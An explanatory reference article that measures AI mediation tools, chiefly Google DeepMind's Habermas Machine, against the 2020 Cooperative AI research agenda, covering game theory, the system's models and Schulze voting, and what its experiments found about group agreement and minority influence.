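# AI That Helps People Deliberate and Negotiate, Measured Against the 2020 Cooperative AI Agenda

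## What the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda wanted for people

Cooperative AI is a field of artificial intelligence research on helping individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It takes its name and scope from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), a research agenda that eight authors prepared for a workshop that December. Seven of them worked at the AI company DeepMind, and the eighth, Allan Dafoe, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University. According to GovAI's summary, the paper led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation to support work on the problems it raised.

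Most of the 2020 agenda concerns machines that cooperate with other machines or with their users. A smaller part concerns helping people who want different things reach an arrangement that leaves them all better off. That part has since grown into its own line of research. Developers have built language models that write statements for divided groups to endorse, mediate disputes and support public consultations. The best known is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts a group's joint position from its members' written opinions. In July 2026, researchers, democracy practitioners and developers of such tools met in Seoul at a workshop co-hosted by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which later described it in *Supercooperation* (2026). Whether these systems show skill at cooperation or only write fluent summaries depends on what one thinks cooperation requires, and the agenda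 is unusually exact about that.

### Mixed motives

Dafoe and colleagues see a cooperation problem wherever people could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Its difficulty depends mostly on how far their interests coincide. Cases range from pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the other, to pure conflict, where one party's gain is always the other's loss. In the broad middle, the parties have mixed motives because their interests are partly shared and partly opposed. For example, a landlord and a tenant both want the flat let but disagree about the rent.

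Cooperation is impossible only under pure conflict, which is rare. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of the simplest games, in which two players have two choices each and rank the four possible outcomes. The vast majority of the 144 distinct games contain some common interest. AI research had nonetheless concentrated on games of pure conflict such as chess, Go and two-player poker. In a rough keyword analysis of citations, they found that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

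### A tool between people, and a planner above them

The agenda describes two roles for AI in cooperation among humans. The first is as an intermediary tool that makes it easier for people to deal with each other, as translation software does. The second comes from what Dafoe and colleagues call the planner perspective. The designer tries to raise the welfare of a whole population by changing the setting in which its members interact, such as a social media platform, a voting rule or a policy, rather than by improving individual skill. A mediation system can fit either description, because it helps particular people understand each other and also sets the procedure that turns their views into a result.

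Dafoe and colleagues separate both roles from AI alignment, the effort to make a machine do what its user intends. They call alignment a "vertical" problem because the human principal has priority over the machine. Cooperative AI mainly concerns "horizontal" coordination among several principals, all of whose preferences should count. An assistant that serves each of two quarrelling neighbours perfectly may still not settle their quarrel. The remaining problems are bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment, which Dafoe and colleagues thought alignment research had relatively neglected.

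In May 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider public in a *Nature* comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". They argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, and they called for work on social tools and infrastructure as well as on cooperative games, according to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah divided the comment's subject into cooperation between AI systems, between an AI system and a human, and between humans, with machine translation as the example of the last. Shah, a DeepMind researcher giving a personal view, felt best about systems that promote cooperation between others, because he saw the most room for improvement there.

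### Four capabilities and four games

Dafoe and colleagues name four capabilities that cooperation depends on: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate these capabilities with small games between two players, Row and Column, who choose at the same time. Each pair of numbers in the table is Row's payoff followed by Column's.

| Game (first action / second action) | Both take the first | Row first, Column second | Row second, Column first | Both take the second |
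|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance (problem C / problem D) | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Stag Hunt (stag / hare) | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken (swerve / straight) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

The assurance game shows how cooperation can depend on understanding. Two researchers are choosing what to work on. Column prefers problem C whatever Row does, while Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. If Row knows this, both choose C and get their best outcome. If Row doesn't, the payoffs mean that Row should choose C only if the chance that Column will do so is above about 52%. If Row thinks the chance is lower, Row picks D and works alone, and both do worse. Their interests didn't prevent them from cooperating; Row just didn't know Column's preference,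 which Column could have told Row in a sentence.

Knowing the payoffs is no longer enough in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters, Row and Column, can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets −1.2, while a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other does. The game has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. With these payoffs, a hunter needs to be about 55% sure that the other will hunt stag before it is worth the risk. Communication solves this problem. If Row says "stag" and Column believes it, Column's best reply is to hunt stag, so Row does best by hunting stag as announced. Row has no motive to lie, because misleading Column would not raise Row's payoff from hunting hare.

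In Chicken, the players' interests conflict, and talk helps much less. Two drivers, Row and Column, head for each other, and each would most like to go straight while the other swerves. Row can say they will go straight, but Column knows Row would say that anyway, and may pretend not to have heard. Economists call a message like this cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. The players can talk at length and still crash. Dafoe and colleagues propose commitment as the remedy. If Row can credibly bind themselves to going straight, Column's best reply is to swerve. This prevents the crash, but whoever commits first gets the larger share.

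A neutral third party could do better here. The agenda mentions correlated equilibria, in which players follow a common signal. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin and tells one driver to swerve and the other to go straight. Each does best to obey if the other does, and each can expect a payoff of 1. So communication can resolve some conflicts of interest if it comes from a source both sides are willing to follow.

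In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0 when they could have had 1. Both already know everything about the game, and Dafoe and colleagues conclude that better understanding or communication would not help. A conditional commitment would help, because if Row can bind themselves to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column prefers to cooperate too. The difficulty is making the promise binding. Commitment devices may be "soft", such as a penalty that changes the incentives, or "hard", such as burning one's boats, which removes an option. They may also need the consent of several parties, as a legal contract does.

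Institutions, in the agenda's broad sense, are the conventions, norms and formal rules that structure behaviour, and many of them change the game. The simplest change is to repeat it. With the payoffs above, a player who defects gains 0.5 at once but loses 1 in every later round if the partner stops cooperating in response. Cooperation can therefore hold if the players value each round at least a third as much as the one before. Talk then becomes useful again, because the players have a good equilibrium to agree on.

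*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an AI partner. A single exchange of messages before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every further round added less than one percentage point. The AI followed the rule it had stated and rarely defected first, so there was little for later conversation to repair. Because the AI was a player, the result is limited evidence about tools that mediate between two people. It does support the agenda's distinction between repetition, which makes cooperation possible, and communication, which helps the players settle on it.

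Better text from an AI system can fix people's ignorance of what others want and their failures to coordinate. When people gain by bluffing, whether the text helps depends on whether they trust its source. When they gain by breaking their word, it does nothing unless something else holds them to it. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is both the harder and the more important kind of cooperation problem.

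### The tools that the agenda named

Machine translation is the agenda's most developed example of AI as a tool between people. Dafoe and colleagues expected it to increase trade and productivity by removing barriers to communication, and they grouped it with speech-to-text and text-to-speech systems. The agenda addresses another failure of information in a single sentence, which suggests that trusted AI advisers could help people better understand the consequences of their actions.

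The agenda's proposals for mixed motives go further. People who negotiate have reason to misstate what they want, so the agenda turns to mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested people produce a good collective result. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if telling the truth is in each participant's own interest. One of the agenda's examples is the median mechanism. Suppose a town must choose a speed limit, and each resident has a favourite and likes other limits less the further they are from it. The town asks for everyone's favourite and adopts the median. If the median is 40, a resident who wants 30 gains nothing by claiming to want 10, because the median stays at 40. Claiming to want 50 could only move the result further from 30. The rule and the shape of the preferences make honesty the best policy, even for residents who care only about getting the limit they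 want. With other kinds of preferences such rules may not exist, and the agenda cites several impossibility theorems to that effect.

AI was to help by devising new incentive-compatible mechanisms for settings too complex for pen and paper, and by "acting as a trustworthy mediator". The agenda does not explain what such a mediator would do or how it would earn trust. It does mention cryptographic methods that let others use information for one narrow purpose while keeping it otherwise private. A mediator that hears confidential positions from both sides would need something similar.

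For larger groups, the agenda points to Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions. Voting theory usually represents a person's preferences as a ranking or a set of scores. Dafoe and colleagues describe Polis as an attempt to model preferences from a wider set of features, including opinions that people express in their own words. They hoped for richer institutions built on such data, but cautioned that a mechanism designed with machine learning may perform better than a plain vote and be much harder to understand. They wondered how much of people's attachment to democratic procedures depends on good results and how much on simplicity and transparency.

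The agenda set no measurable target for any of these tools. It called for training environments in which cooperative capabilities are measurable, but did not specify how much better off a good mediator should leave two parties, or compared with what. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which grew out of the paper, has since supplied part of the answer in its funding guidance, *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*. The foundation requires that a system directly address the mixed-motive side of a problem, asks applicants to define what counts as a beneficial outcome, and recommends comparison with human performance where possible. It lists text summarization among the uses that will mostly fall outside the guidance's scope. The foundation still describes cooperative intelligence as a set of skills that researchers have not yet fully defined.

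### Two senses of common ground

The 2020 paper uses "common ground" as a term from the study of language, meaning the background knowledge that participants in an interaction presume they share, such as a vocabulary, without which a message has no meaning. It counts machine translation as finding common ground between humans because translation connects one set of words with another. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, which introduced the Habermas Machine, uses the phrase for what a divided group can jointly accept on a social or political issue. The shared phrase makes the agenda look closer to later deliberation systems than it is. Two neighbours can follow each other's arguments perfectly, and so have common ground in the 2020 sense, without finding any position on the issue that both accept.

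Tantum Collins co-wrote both papers, and is listed with a DeepMind affiliation on the 2020 agenda and as "Teddy Collins" among the external authors on the 2024 paper. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* gives the 2024 author's name as Tantum. Collins led a research team at DeepMind and works on how machine learning can improve democratic governance, according to GovAI's page *Tantum Collins*. The agenda's acknowledgements also include Chris Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick, who both later co-wrote the Habermas Machine paper. This is evidence of continuity among the people involved, but it does not establish that the agenda caused the system or that the system's builders set out to meet the agenda's aims.

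### Four tests

Dafoe and colleagues offered no checklist for judging tools of this kind. The four tests below are this reference's own reading of their agenda.

1. Does the system predict what people will accept? This comes from the capability of understanding. The agenda warns that people may be unable to state their preferences fully, or may lack conscious access to them, so repeating accurately what someone wrote is weaker evidence than predicting how that person will judge a proposal they have not seen.

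2. Does it find options that raise joint welfare? This is the definition of the field turned into a question. A statement that everyone signs because it commits them to nothing leaves them where they were. A joint gain is an improvement on the status quo or on a simple split, and it often comes from trading: one heir cares about the house and the other about the savings, and both do better than if they had halved each. Outsiders matter as well, since Dafoe and colleagues warn that people who cooperate can do so at the expense of those they exclude, as price-fixing firms do.

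3. Does it work when people have reason to misreport? Most experiments ask volunteers for their honest opinions. In a real dispute, someone who would settle for a moderate plan may describe an extreme one in order to pull the draft that way. A system passes if its results hold up when participants know how it works and have something to win by gaming it.

4. Do the agreements lead to action that is kept? The Prisoner's Dilemma is the reason for asking. Two parties can understand each other completely, endorse the same text in good faith and still each have an incentive to break it the next day. To pass, a system needs a link to something that holds people to their word, such as a contract, a reputation at stake or a public body with the power to act, and the evidence has to come from what people did afterwards.

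## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine drafts dozens of candidate joint statements from a group's written opinions, then holds a simulated election among them using predicted votes. Google DeepMind named the system after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who emphasized the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding.

### One round, step by step

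A round starts from a yes-or-no question about British public life, such as whether voting should be compulsory. The participants, usually five, never talk to one another. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, put the length of a round at about 15 minutes. It goes as follows:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion and the reasons for it.
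2. The machine uses the opinions to write several candidate statements. Each person rates and ranks them, and the statement with the best combined ranking goes back to the group.
3. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
4. The machine writes revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner. The participants rank these too.
5. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised winner.

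A group could keep critiquing and revising, but the 2024 experiments stopped after one round of critiques. According to *habermas machine*, an online explainer based on the 2024 paper and its supplementary materials, participants wrote three to ten sentences and chose among four statements. They also rated their agreement with a plain position, such as "Voting should be compulsory", before and after the round, which let the researchers measure how their views changed.

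*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the system's predecessor, and its appendix sets out the writing rules more fully. Participants had five minutes to write their opinions, which had to be 10 to 200 words long, and the text box blocked pasting to discourage people from borrowing views from elsewhere.

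The explainer describes one session on compulsory voting. The first winning statement acknowledged that compulsion might have benefits but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which none of the five participants had suggested. The revised statements changed only minor details. At the end, four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped taking part by the critique stage. The machine can therefore propose a compromise that a faithful summary of the opinions would not contain. But this is a single illustrative session, and the researchers had altered it so that each of the four candidate statements came from a different version of the system.

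### Two models and an election

The machine consists of two language models and a voting rule. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, that the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further on examples of a particular task. The larger one, the generative model, has 70 billion parameters and writes candidate statements based on the question and everyone's opinions.

The smaller one, with 1.4 billion parameters, is the personalized reward model. It takes the question, one person's opinion and one candidate statement, and outputs a score for how likely that person is to rank the candidate above the others. The machine scores every candidate for every person, then sorts each person's scores into a predicted ballot. It then picks the winning statement using the Schulze rule, a method for counting ranked ballots.

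Each of these simulated elections probably had 16 candidates in the 2024 experiments. The explainer and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) both give that figure. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues mentions 32, but only as an example of what the design allows. The machine runs the whole procedure four times to produce the four statements that people see. With five participants, that makes 64 drafts and 320 predicted scores before anyone votes.

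The participants then vote on the four finalists, and the system again counts the votes by the Schulze rule. They can reject a statement that the reward model wrongly expected them to like, but they can't choose a draft that lost in the simulation, because they never see it. Platforms such as Polis and Remesh also use a table of people's ratings of statements, but their participants vote on the statements directly. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) notes that in systems like the Habermas Machine, language models both write the statements and infer the table used to choose among them.

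### What the models learned from

Both models learned from 2,110 UK participants, recruited through a crowdsourcing platform, who went through the same kind of deliberation. The sample was reasonably representative of the population, except that it had too few people over 65.

The researchers trained the generative model in three rounds on its own highest-rated statements. According to the explainer, they kept statements whose average quality rating from participants was above 5 on a seven-point scale, and each round used roughly 5,000 examples. The predecessor's generative model also learned from quality ratings alone. Bakker and colleagues explain that they did not select for agreement as well because they wanted the candidates to keep taking different stances, so that the later selection step would have real alternatives.

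The reward model learned from rankings. Each participant ranked four statements, which yields six pairs with a preferred statement in each. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning such comparisons into scores. If a person's scores for two statements are a and b, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

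This specialized training mattered more than model size for predicting people's rankings. Without any fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, predicted the rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model.

A reward model can still be less accurate for some people than for others. Tessler and colleagues mention people who struggle to put their views into words and people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English. If the model wrongly predicts their preferences, the simulated election counts ballots they would not have cast. As one remedy, the 2026 paper proposes showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

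All of this training concerns which statements people prefer. No part of the system estimates what anyone would gain or lose if a statement were carried out. The machine therefore optimizes for endorsement, and it will find joint gains only where people recognize them and rank statements higher because of them.

### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

The Schulze rule compares statements two at a time. If one statement beats each of the others head to head, it wins. Sometimes none does. Suppose that seven people rank three statements, A, B and C:

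| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 5–2, because the three people in the first row and the two in the last row rank A higher. B also beats C by 5–2, but C beats A by 4–3. The majorities form a cycle, so whichever statement wins, most of the group would have preferred another.

The rule breaks the cycle by counting indirect victories. A path from one statement to another is a chain of head-to-head wins, and it is only as strong as its weakest link. As *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) sets out, the rule takes each pair of statements and compares the strongest path in one direction with the strongest path in the other. Measuring each win by the number of people on the winning side gives these results:

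| Pair | Strongest path forward | Strongest path back | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 5 | B to C to A: 4, the lower of 5 and 4 | A |
| A and C | A to B to C: 5, the lower of 5 and 5 | C to A: 4 | A |
| B and C | B to C: 5 | C to A to B: 4, the lower of 4 and 5 | B |

A wins because it has the stronger path against both B and C. The rule in effect overrides the narrowest majority, the 4–3 for C over A, because A beats B and B beats C by larger majorities.

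According to the explainer, the designers chose this rule because it resists strategic voting and is independent of clones. Clones are a set of candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. Under a rule that is independent of clones, adding or removing one doesn't change the chances of any candidate outside the set. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) includes a proof that the rule has this property. Very few rules with this property are also monotonic, meaning that a candidate can't lose by moving up on someone's ballot.

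Clones matter here because a language model that answers the same prompt 16 times is likely to produce several versions of the same statement, and the designers blocked only exact repeats. Suppose the machine writes statement A in three slightly different wordings, and each of A's three supporters prefers a different one. If the group counted only first choices, each wording would get one vote, and statements B and C, with two supporters each, would tie for the lead. A would have led with three votes if the machine had written it only once. Under the Schulze rule, one of the three wordings of A still wins, so the result doesn't depend on how many times the model rewords a statement.

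The guarantee covers only true clones, meaning drafts that are ranked next to each other on every ballot. Two drafts that differ by one sentence may have another draft ranked between them on someone's ballot, and Chooi and colleagues warn that the number of such near-copies can then still affect the outcome. They also object that the rule favours majorities too much for a system that is supposed to find common ground.

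### The 2022 predecessor

In the system that Bakker and colleagues built, groups of four or five people wrote opinions, a fine-tuned Chinchilla model produced 16 candidate statements, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each one. Participants then rated the selected statements for agreement and quality. The process did not include elections or critiques. The study involved 3,211 people in 746 groups and cost about £46,000. The final reward model was trained on 10,434 pairs of ratings.

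To choose among the 16 candidates, the system combined the predicted scores with a social welfare function, a formula that turns the welfare of individuals into a single number for the group. If u₁ to uₙ are the scores of n people, the utilitarian version takes the average:

W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

The Rawlsian version, after the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the person who is worst off:

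W = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

Both are extreme cases of one family of formulas, in which a parameter α sets how much inequality counts against a statement:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the formula gives the average score. As α grows, low scores count more, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. At α = 1, the nth root of the product of all n scores replaces the formula.

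Suppose that the reward model predicts these scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, for five people and two statements:

| Statement | Predicted scores | Utilitarian | Rawlsian | Root of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Y | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The utilitarian formula picks X, which delights four people and leaves out the fifth. The other two pick Y, which everybody can live with.

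In practice, the choice of formula made no measurable difference when Bakker and colleagues tested it. Participants rated statements that the system had selected by each of the three formulas, and no formula's selections scored higher than the others', even by that formula's own standard. The researchers suggest that the utilitarian selections already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters, which left the other formulas little to improve. A formula can also choose only from the generative model's drafts, and 16 drafts based on the same opinions may contain no pair as different as X and Y.

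The designers later replaced the formulas with an election because the formulas assume that one person's 6 expresses the same strength of feeling as another's. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call this assumption questionable and add that it may reward people who exaggerate. For example, if four people give statement P a 5 and statement Q a 4, while a fifth gives P a 4 and Q a 5, P wins on the total, 24 to 21. If the fifth person exaggerates and gives P a 1 and Q a 7, Q wins 23 to 21. In an election between P and Q, the fifth person has one vote either way, so P wins 4–1. The machine predicts scores from written opinions, so a participant who wanted to exaggerate would have to write a more extreme opinion than they hold.

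Rankings have a drawback too, because they discard information about how strongly people feel. If X beats Y 4–1 in an election, no one can tell from the ballots whether the fifth person rejects X outright or only mildly prefers Y.

### What the design leaves out

Neither system checks facts. Bakker and colleagues did not train theirs for factual accuracy, and they warn that its statements could contain false information. By design, the Habermas Machine leaves accuracy aside and focuses on combining opinions fairly, whatever their content. If most of a group is wrong about what a policy costs, the group statement may repeat the mistake. Citizens' assemblies try to prevent this by hearing from experts, and deliberative polls, which survey people before and after organized discussion, give participants balanced briefing materials.

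The machine doesn't share out speaking time or moderate the conversation. Tessler and colleagues assume that a human moderator or another system would do this. Participants don't choose the subject. In the 2022 study, the researchers wrote 152 questions, had Chinchilla generate 3,500 more from them, and kept 2,922 after removing unsuitable ones, including any that seemed likely to provoke extremist views. The later experiments also used questions from a language model.

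The group statements from the 2024 experiments describe shared views, typically in the form "we believe". The same software could instead list what a group agrees and disagrees on, or propose a plan of action. In every case, its output is a nonbinding proposal that people may reject.

The largest omission is contact between the participants, who never address each other. The machine receives each person's views privately and then makes a proposal, an approach mediators call caucus mediation. Tessler and colleagues see advantages in this, since people have less reason to say things to look good and may be more open when no one can trace an opinion back to them. In a real dispute, privacy might also let people admit that they would accept a compromise without weakening their bargaining position.

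Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this design has people participate only individually and in private. They give opinions and evaluate texts, and the machine handles the steps between. The objection is strong if deliberation means giving reasons to one another, because participants can criticize a draft but can't question the people whose views it reflects. It matters less when the task is to settle the wording of a document.

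Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may do little to build trust, empathy and reciprocity. They leave open whether people need these to write a good proposal, and whether a policy a group supports in principle can work if its members have no reason to trust each other.

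## What the Habermas Machine experiments found about agreement

In their 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups would endorse the machine's statements and whether the members' own views would move closer together. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, many of them recruited online. They deliberated on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatize the National Health Service, and no real decision depended on what they agreed. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about disputes in which somebody stands to lose money or a home than about how people form and revise opinions.

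### The comparison with human mediators

One experiment compared the machine with human mediators, using 439 people in 75 groups of nominally six. The researchers chose one person at random from each group, then trained and paid that person to write statements for the rest. The others preferred the machine's statements to the mediator's 56% of the time, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues note in their 2026 essay that the machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

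The machine's margin is modest, since 14 out of every 25 people would pick its statement over the mediator's. According to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*, the margin held when the researchers controlled for length, so the machine did not win just by writing more. But according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, human and machine statements did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's view. The machine's advantage may therefore come more from clear prose than from a better grasp of what divided the group, though the two are hard to separate because people gave one verdict on the whole text.

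The mediators were also amateurs. They came from the same pool as everyone else, though the online explainer *habermas machine* isn't quite right to call them untrained. A professional would normally question the parties and try out ideas on them before proposing anything, but these mediators worked only from short written opinions. They had no critique phase, so the experiment compared only first statements. Nobody knows how statements they revised after hearing objections would have compared with the machine's revised statements. The machine's text had also already beaten other drafts in a simulated election, while the mediators had no forecast of how the group would vote.

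The experiment supports the claim that a fine-tuned language model can write a first draft that ordinary people like slightly better than one by a briefed peer, but it provides no evidence that the machine outperforms experienced mediators, even at drafting. Tessler and colleagues describe human mediators as competitive with the AI in groups of up to five. They see promise in the machine's speed and scale, since no person could combine a thousand opinions by hand, but the 2024 experiments did not include groups of that size.

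### How far opinions moved

The researchers used participants' ratings before and after each round to calculate group agreement, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of the group on each side. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous.

After deliberation with the machine, group agreement rose by about eight points on average. The Taipei Times (2024) explains that if 100 people start out evenly split, this means four of them change sides, making the split 54 to 46. In a group of five, one person's move to the larger side widens the gap between the sides by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one such move in every five groups.

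In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, which is compatible with the eight-point change. If an extra 15.8% of groups went from four against one to unanimous, gaining 40 points each, the average would rise by about six points. Much of the convergence may therefore have come from lone dissenters joining the rest. On a question that split the public evenly, a random group of five would be unanimous only about 6% of the time. That 22.8% of groups were unanimous before any mediation suggests that many of the questions were fairly lopsided, although groups with fewer members would also raise the figure.

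Participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds. They reported some change in the other 40% or so, which is far more than four people in 100. The two figures can differ because someone can become less sure of an opinion without changing sides, and moves in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

To test whether people converge simply because they learn what others think, the researchers had 372 people rate one another's opinions without seeing a group statement. Group agreement did not change, so exposure to other views was not enough. But these participants also had no statements to rank, no draft to criticize and no winning statement to respond to. The control therefore shows that something else in the full procedure moves opinions, but not whether it is the machine's writing.

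The mediator experiment gives some reason to doubt that the machine itself is what brings opinions together. Data Phoenix reports that opinions converged about as much in rounds that the human mediator won as in rounds that the machine won. The convergence may come from the process, in which people set out their reasons, read a text that presents their disagreement as resolvable, and vote on it. If so, a competent person could write the text, and the machine's contribution would be to write it quickly and cheaply.

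This comparison has two weaknesses. Participants read both statements before choosing between them, so even when the human mediator's statement won, they had also read the machine's. Participants also chose the winners, and human mediators presumably won when they wrote unusually well, so their winning statements are probably a poor guide to human mediation in general. A cleaner test would randomly assign some groups to see only a human mediator's statements and others to see only the machine's.

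In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised concerns about how the machine's perceived objectivity affected participants' judgements. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method or the tuning of the model. The letter calls for research on how such perceptions affect the outcome. A different voting rule might have picked a different winning statement. If participants think the winning statement neutrally reflects the group's opinions, some of their movement towards it is based on a mistake.

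It is also unclear how much a rise in group agreement is worth. Palomo Hernández objects that the machine's design overrates agreement as a goal of deliberation. The agreement score rises by the same 40 points whether the last dissenter has learned something, won a real concession or grown tired of disagreeing. Only the concession would be a joint gain in the 2020 agenda's sense. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that the study did not measure respect, trust or empathy between participants.

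### Why opinions drifted towards the majority

If lone dissenters accounted for much of the shift in opinion, the machine may have sided with the majority. The researchers tested this with text embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They calculated which weighted mixture of a group's individual opinions best predicted the winning statement. As Chooi and colleagues explain, they used members' initial ratings to divide each group into those who at least somewhat agreed with the position and those who at least somewhat disagreed. The smaller camp was the minority.

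Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to the minority's share of the group. Their weight rose to 0.36, above that share, in the statements revised after critiques. One likely reason is that people who disagree with a draft have more to criticize in it.

Yet participants' own opinions drifted more towards the majority. Both findings can hold, because the weights describe texts and the drift describes people. Take a scale on which every majority opinion sits at +1, every minority opinion sits at −1, and 0 is the line between the two sides. If the minority's weight is w, the statement sits at

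(1 − w) × 1 + w × (−1) = 1 − 2w.

The two measured weights then give these positions:

| Statement | Minority weight | Position | Distance from the majority | Distance from the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.29 | +0.42 | 0.58 | 1.42 |
| Revised | 0.36 | +0.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 |

Even with extra weight for the minority, the revised statement lies on the majority's side of the line, and it would reach the other side only if the minority's weight went above 0.5. Members of the minority are almost twice as far from the statement as members of the majority, and if everyone moves part of the way towards it, only members of the minority can cross the line. For example, moving halfway takes a mild opponent from −0.2 to +0.04, which is a change of sides, while a mild supporter moves from +0.2 to +0.24 and stays on the same side.

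This assumes that the text itself changes people's views. They may instead have noticed which side the winning statement favoured and adjusted their views to fit in. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The 372 people who only rated opinions never saw a text presented as their group's position, so the fact that their views stayed steady doesn't rule out conformity among those who did.

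A weight of 0.36 can also overstate the minority's influence, because it measures only how closely the group statement resembles the minority's opinions. If a statement endorses exactly the policy the majority wanted but adds that some members worry about the cost, the addition brings the text closer to the minority's opinions, yet the minority gains only a mention. Chris Summerfield, one of the machine's designers, told the Taipei Times that it broadly follows the majority while acknowledging the minority's view, so that the minority does not feel deeply disenfranchised. The measure can also err in the opposite direction. Tessler and colleagues call it imperfect because common ground often involves new ideas that go beyond a mixture of the original opinions.

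The figures are also averages, and Chooi and colleagues stress that they do not guarantee a minority any influence in a particular group, which would require a different voting rule. Even guaranteed influence in proportion to a minority's size may be too little for some people. Melanie Garson, a conflict resolution expert at University College London, told the Taipei Times that some minorities might be too small to influence a statement yet feel its effects disproportionately. If one member of a group of five discussing step-free access to railway stations uses a wheelchair, a weight of 0.2 is proportional, but that member has far more at stake than the others.

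### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the experiments relied on volunteers from an online platform. To better reflect the public, the researchers also recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, working with the Sortition Foundation, a UK company that promotes choosing citizens by lot for public decision-making. This virtual citizens' assembly met for three sessions and considered nine questions, on subjects from Brexit to universal childcare. Its members deliberated in small groups through the machine, without gathering in one room and hearing experts as they would in an ordinary citizens' assembly.

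The researchers again found that views within groups converged. The assembly also let them check whether different groups moved in the same direction. If half of the groups move towards yes and the other half towards no, each group becomes more united but the public as a whole stays as divided as before. The researchers found some evidence of a common shift across groups on five of the nine questions, but none on Brexit.

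At a public event in 2025, an audience member asked Michael Henry Tessler, the study's joint lead author, about attitude change on polarized topics like Brexit. According to The GovLab, he said that the shifts were small but significant and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected. Nine questions are too few to establish which issues people will change their minds about. His answer is plausible, though, because 15 minutes of reading and rating is unlikely to change a view that someone has defended for years. It also suggests that the machine has the least effect on the conflicts where people most want help.

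### Checks for bias in the model

Many groups can shift in the same direction even when the mediator is unbiased. If most people in the country lean one way on childcare, most small groups will have a majority on that side, and movement towards each group's majority will add up to a national trend. But a biased mediator would produce the same pattern. A human mediator with a political leaning affects one group at a time, whereas a language model biased slightly towards yes would nudge every group that uses it.

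Tessler and colleagues checked for this by finding the component of the embeddings that separates a position from its opposite, such as "Voting should be compulsory" from "Voting should not be compulsory". They then placed each opinion and group statement along that line. According to *habermas machine*, the statements usually fell between the opinions they drew on, as compromises would. The researchers also found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and how participants changed their minds.

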